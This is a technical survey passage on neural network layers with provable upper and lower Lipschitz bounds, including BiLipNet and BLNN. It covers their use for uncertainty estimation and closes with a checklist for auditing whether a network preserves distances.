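*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) builds orthogonal convolution kernels explicitly. It combines the kernels of simpler orthogonal convolutions into one with the same effect as applying them in sequence. If each of the simpler layers preserves length, so does the combined one. The computation needed to build the kernel grows with kernel size and the number of channels, but not with image size.

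An orthogonal convolution followed by a ReLU still has no lower bound. Networks with a bound on stretching often replace the ReLU with a function that sorts pairs of values, which preserves length but maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to the same pair. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope, has a lower bound, but with a slope of 0.1, 20 layers reduce the guarantee to 10⁻²⁰. Orthogonal layers are more useful between blocks that have their own lower bound.

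### Branches that cannot cancel the skip connection

The residual-block theorem needs a small branch because the branch might point in exactly the opposite direction to the skip connection. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, restrict the branch's direction instead. Their layer computes

F(x) = μx + H(x)

where H is monotone, meaning that the dot product of x − y with H(x) − H(y) is never negative. The change in the branch's output then never points against the change in its input, so the layer's lower constant is at least μ however large the branch is.

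With one hidden layer, the construction is

H(x) = Uᵀ · Λ · σ(Ux + b)

The output weights are the transposed input weights, Λ multiplies each hidden unit by a positive number λᵢ, and σ is a non-decreasing activation such as ReLU. If vᵢ and wᵢ are the values that reach hidden unit i for the inputs x and y, the dot product is

⟨x − y, H(x) − H(y)⟩ = Σ λᵢ · (vᵢ − wᵢ) · (σ(vᵢ) − σ(wᵢ))

Because σ never decreases, both brackets have the same sign and no term is negative. For example, with a single input and μ = 0.5, the branch might have a slope of 0 on one side of the ReLU's threshold and 10 on the other, giving the layer slopes of 0.5 and 10.5. An ordinary residual branch of the same size could have a slope of −10.

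Wang and colleagues extend this to branches with many hidden layers, each connected directly to the input and the output. A matrix inequality on the weights guarantees that H is monotone and has a Lipschitz constant of at most ν − μ, so the layer has lower bound μ and upper bound ν. They compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always satisfies the inequality, so training requires no constraints or norm estimates. The full network, BiLipNet, alternates these layers with orthogonal ones, and its bounds are the products of the layers' bounds.

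Wang and colleagues tested BiLipNet on images by replacing the three groups of residual blocks in SNGP with their own layers. They compared it with an SNGP that had the same bounds in each group and no batch normalization in its branches. Both networks had about 14 million parameters.

| Limit c on each SNGP branch | L2 / L1 in each group | SNGP, CIFAR-10 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-10 | SNGP, CIFAR-100 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-100 |
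|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,300,000 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 36.9% | 51.0% |
| 0.65 | 490 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 | 19 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 26.5% | 54.4% |

BiLipNet is far more accurate than SNGP at the same bounds, and tightening the bounds barely changes its accuracy. But this SNGP baseline is weak. An i-ResNet at c = 0.5, where each branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.125, reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10, so contractive branches need not reduce accuracy as much as they appear to in this comparison. With batch normalization, which removes the guarantee, SNGP reached 72.3% on CIFAR-100, 17 points above the best BiLipNet.

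The results for uncertainty are mixed. On CIFAR-10, BiLipNet's calibration error was 0.010 to 0.020, compared with 0.057 to 0.069 for SNGP without batch normalization. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.19 to 0.23, nearly double SNGP's 0.10 to 0.13, a difference that Wang and colleagues call slight. They tested detection of unfamiliar inputs only on two-dimensional points. At the tightest bounds, BiLipNet separated the unfamiliar points from the training data, but SNGP did not fully separate them.

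A BiLipNet branch has about 1.5 times as many parameters as a spectrally normalized branch of the same width. Its convolutional version also needs Fourier transforms during training, which use so much memory that Wang and colleagues had to narrow both networks to fit them on one graphics card. The stated bounds apply to each of the three groups separately, not to the complete classifier.

### Setting both constants for the whole network

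Multiplying the bounds of many layers makes the result loose even when each layer's bound is exact. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks*, avoid this with a network called BLNN, whose overall bounds depend on two chosen numbers, α and β. It processes an input x in these steps:

1. A neural network G computes a convex function of a vector y. (A convex function curves upward or is straight, like a bowl.)
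2. Adding ‖y‖²/(2β) gives a function F(y) that curves upward at least at a fixed rate.
3. An optimizer finds the vector y that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y).
4. The output is this y plus αx.

Because of the curvature from step 2, the best y moves by at most β times the change in x. The best y is also a monotone function of x, so it cannot cancel the term αx. The network's lower and upper bounds are therefore L1 = α and L2 = α + β.

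For a single number x with α = 2 and β = 4, the bounds are 2 and 6. If G is zero, the best y is 4x and the output is 6x, which reaches the upper bound. If G(y) = y²/2, the best y is 0.8x and the output is 2.8x. A steeper G brings the output closer to the lower bound, 2x.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted several designs to a function with a sudden jump to test how much of the permitted stretching each could use. With the upper limit on stretching set to 50, BLNN reached 99.9% of the limit, plain spectral normalization 32.5% and BiLipNet 6.8%. With a limit of 5, BiLipNet reached 98.0%. The test used only one input variable, so it is weak evidence about image networks.

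The drawback is that every prediction requires solving an optimization problem. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi estimate that a single iteration takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary network. Stopping after a finite number of iterations also weakens the guarantee. They prove the upper bound on stretching at every iteration, but they prove the lower bound only in the limit of infinitely many iterations and rely on experiments for finite numbers.

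BLNN is also limited to gradients of convex functions, which excludes even a rotation of the plane. A single BLNN can't represent y = −x because its output is monotone, although Kinoshita and Toyoizumi criticize i-ResNets for the same limitation. In two dimensions, four i-ResNet blocks can represent y = −x by each rotating the plane by 45 degrees. BiLipNet can represent it with one orthogonal layer.

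In the uncertainty experiments, BLNN replaces the gradient penalty in DUQ, the class-centre method. On two crescent-shaped groups of points, BLNN with α = 2 and β = 4 kept the region of high confidence closer to the training data than the original DUQ did. The table gives the results for networks trained on FashionMNIST's 28×28-pixel images.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, NotMNIST (letters) |
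|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 88.9% | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| DUQ with BLNN | 89.9% | 0.896 | 0.964 |

These are clear improvements, but the image experiment used α = 0 and β = 3, so it set no positive lower bound in advance. With a smooth G, the trained network can still have a positive lower bound, but its size depends on the weights. The gain is therefore not evidence that choosing a lower bound improves detection. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried BiLipNet in DUQ and could not find settings that made it competitive.

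The BLNN paper tests a variant on a version of CIFAR-100 to show that the method scales. This variant guarantees the bounds only for selected variables, and the task required monotone behaviour in only one variable, so the test does not show that BLNN can preserve distances between whole images.

### Other recent constructions

*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) derives a two-sided bound for a variational autoencoder's decoder, the network that turns a short code into an image. The decoder raises the dimension, so the dimension theorem does not rule out a lower bound. But the result holds only with high probability and within a small ball around each code, where no activation switches on or off, so it can't show that two distant codes give different images. The proof also requires that encoding a decoded image nearly returns the original code.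 The paper infers this from a finite average squared error, which is not enough because the error has to be small.

The 2026 regression method that appends the raw input to the features has a simpler guarantee, but it reintroduces pixel distances. The published image experiments described here for i-ResNet classifiers, BiLipNet and BLNN use images no larger than 32×32 pixels. A 224×224 photograph has 150,528 numbers, and rearranging it into a 7×7 grid gives 3,072 channels. A single 3×3 convolution between that many channels has 85 million weights. A branch can pass through a narrower layer, because only the main path has to keep the full dimension, but the final features still have 150,528 numbers.

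### Why the output layer needs all the features

The i-ResNet classifier preserves distances up to its last feature map, which has 16,384 numbers. It then applies batch normalization, a nonlinearity and average pooling, which leave 256 numbers. The theorem of Smith and colleagues implies that those 256 features have no positive lower bound on distances over all images. *PIE* (2021) likewise notes that i-RevNet is invertible only up to its last layer.

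BLNN has the same limitation. To reduce the dimension, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi connect two BLNNs through a matrix that drops some of the coordinates, and they acknowledge that only the upper bound is then guaranteed. They also say this arrangement can represent any bi-Lipschitz function into fewer dimensions, but no such function exists. DUQ can also lose the guarantee at its output layer, which multiplies the features by a weight matrix for each class before measuring distances.

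A classifier may pool its features to choose a class, as long as the uncertainty score uses the unpooled features. But a Gaussian process works poorly with thousands of features. If 3,072 features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two random feature vectors are about 78 apart, and most distances lie within 2 of that value. With the similarity exp(−d²/2), which has a length scale of 1, the similarity of every such pair is practically zero, so the Gaussian process can't distinguish a new image of a familiar kind from an unfamiliar one. A length scale of 78 gives nearly every pair a similarity of about 0.61. Real features are correlated, which reduces the problem, but the length scale must still be chosen carefully.

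SNGP's approximation of the Gaussian process would lose the guarantee again. It uses random cosine functions to reduce 3,072 features to 1,024 numbers, so some distant inputs get identical values and the same uncertainty. An exact Gaussian process avoids this, but for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images it needs a matrix of 2.5 billion similarities, which takes up 10 gigabytes in single precision.

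A density model such as DDU's has too little data to fit at full dimension. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix requires estimating about 205,000 covariance values per class for 640 features, and about 134 million for the i-ResNet's 16,384. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with 16,384 features the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 11,385 directions. The model then needs extra assumptions about those directions, and these assumptions largely determine how it scores an unfamiliar image.

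An i-ResNet can instead serve as the density model itself. It maps each image to a vector with a simple known distribution and corrects for how much the network stretches volume. Computing this correction exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the dimension, so Behrmann and colleagues approximate it with a series, which makes training about four times slower. An error of 0.01 bits per dimension, summed over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, changes the image's density by a factor of about 2 billion. A high-density image can still be atypical. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 away from it.

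### Auditing an existing network

The first three checks need only a description of the network and its settings. If a network fails the first check, it has no lower bound that holds over all inputs. If it fails any of the next three, the layer-by-layer proof does not work, although the network may still preserve distances.

1. Count the numbers in an input and the numbers from which the output layer computes its uncertainty. Count after any pooling, projection, selection of a token or random features. If the second count is smaller, skip to check 6.
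2. List every operation on the main path, outside the branches. Each one needs a positive lower constant. ReLU, max pooling, layer normalization and strided 1×1 convolutions on the skip connection usually have none.
3. Multiply the limits within each branch, including those on normalization layers and the largest slope of the activation. The product must be below 1, unless the block uses monotone branches or additive coupling.
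4. Switch the trained network to inference mode and merge each normalization layer with a neighbouring convolution where possible. Compute the norms with a method that cannot underestimate them, for the padding and image size that the network will use.
5. Multiply the constants of all blocks and main-path layers to get L1 and L2. Compare L2/L1 with how much farther unfamiliar inputs lie from the training data than familiar ones do. If L2/L1 is larger, the bound does not guarantee that the detector ranks them correctly.
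6. Test the actual code on familiar images, unfamiliar images and noise. If the network is invertible, reconstruct the inputs from the features, and otherwise search for distant inputs with nearly the same features. A collision, or a reconstruction error too large for the claimed L1, disproves the bound, but passing the test does not prove it.
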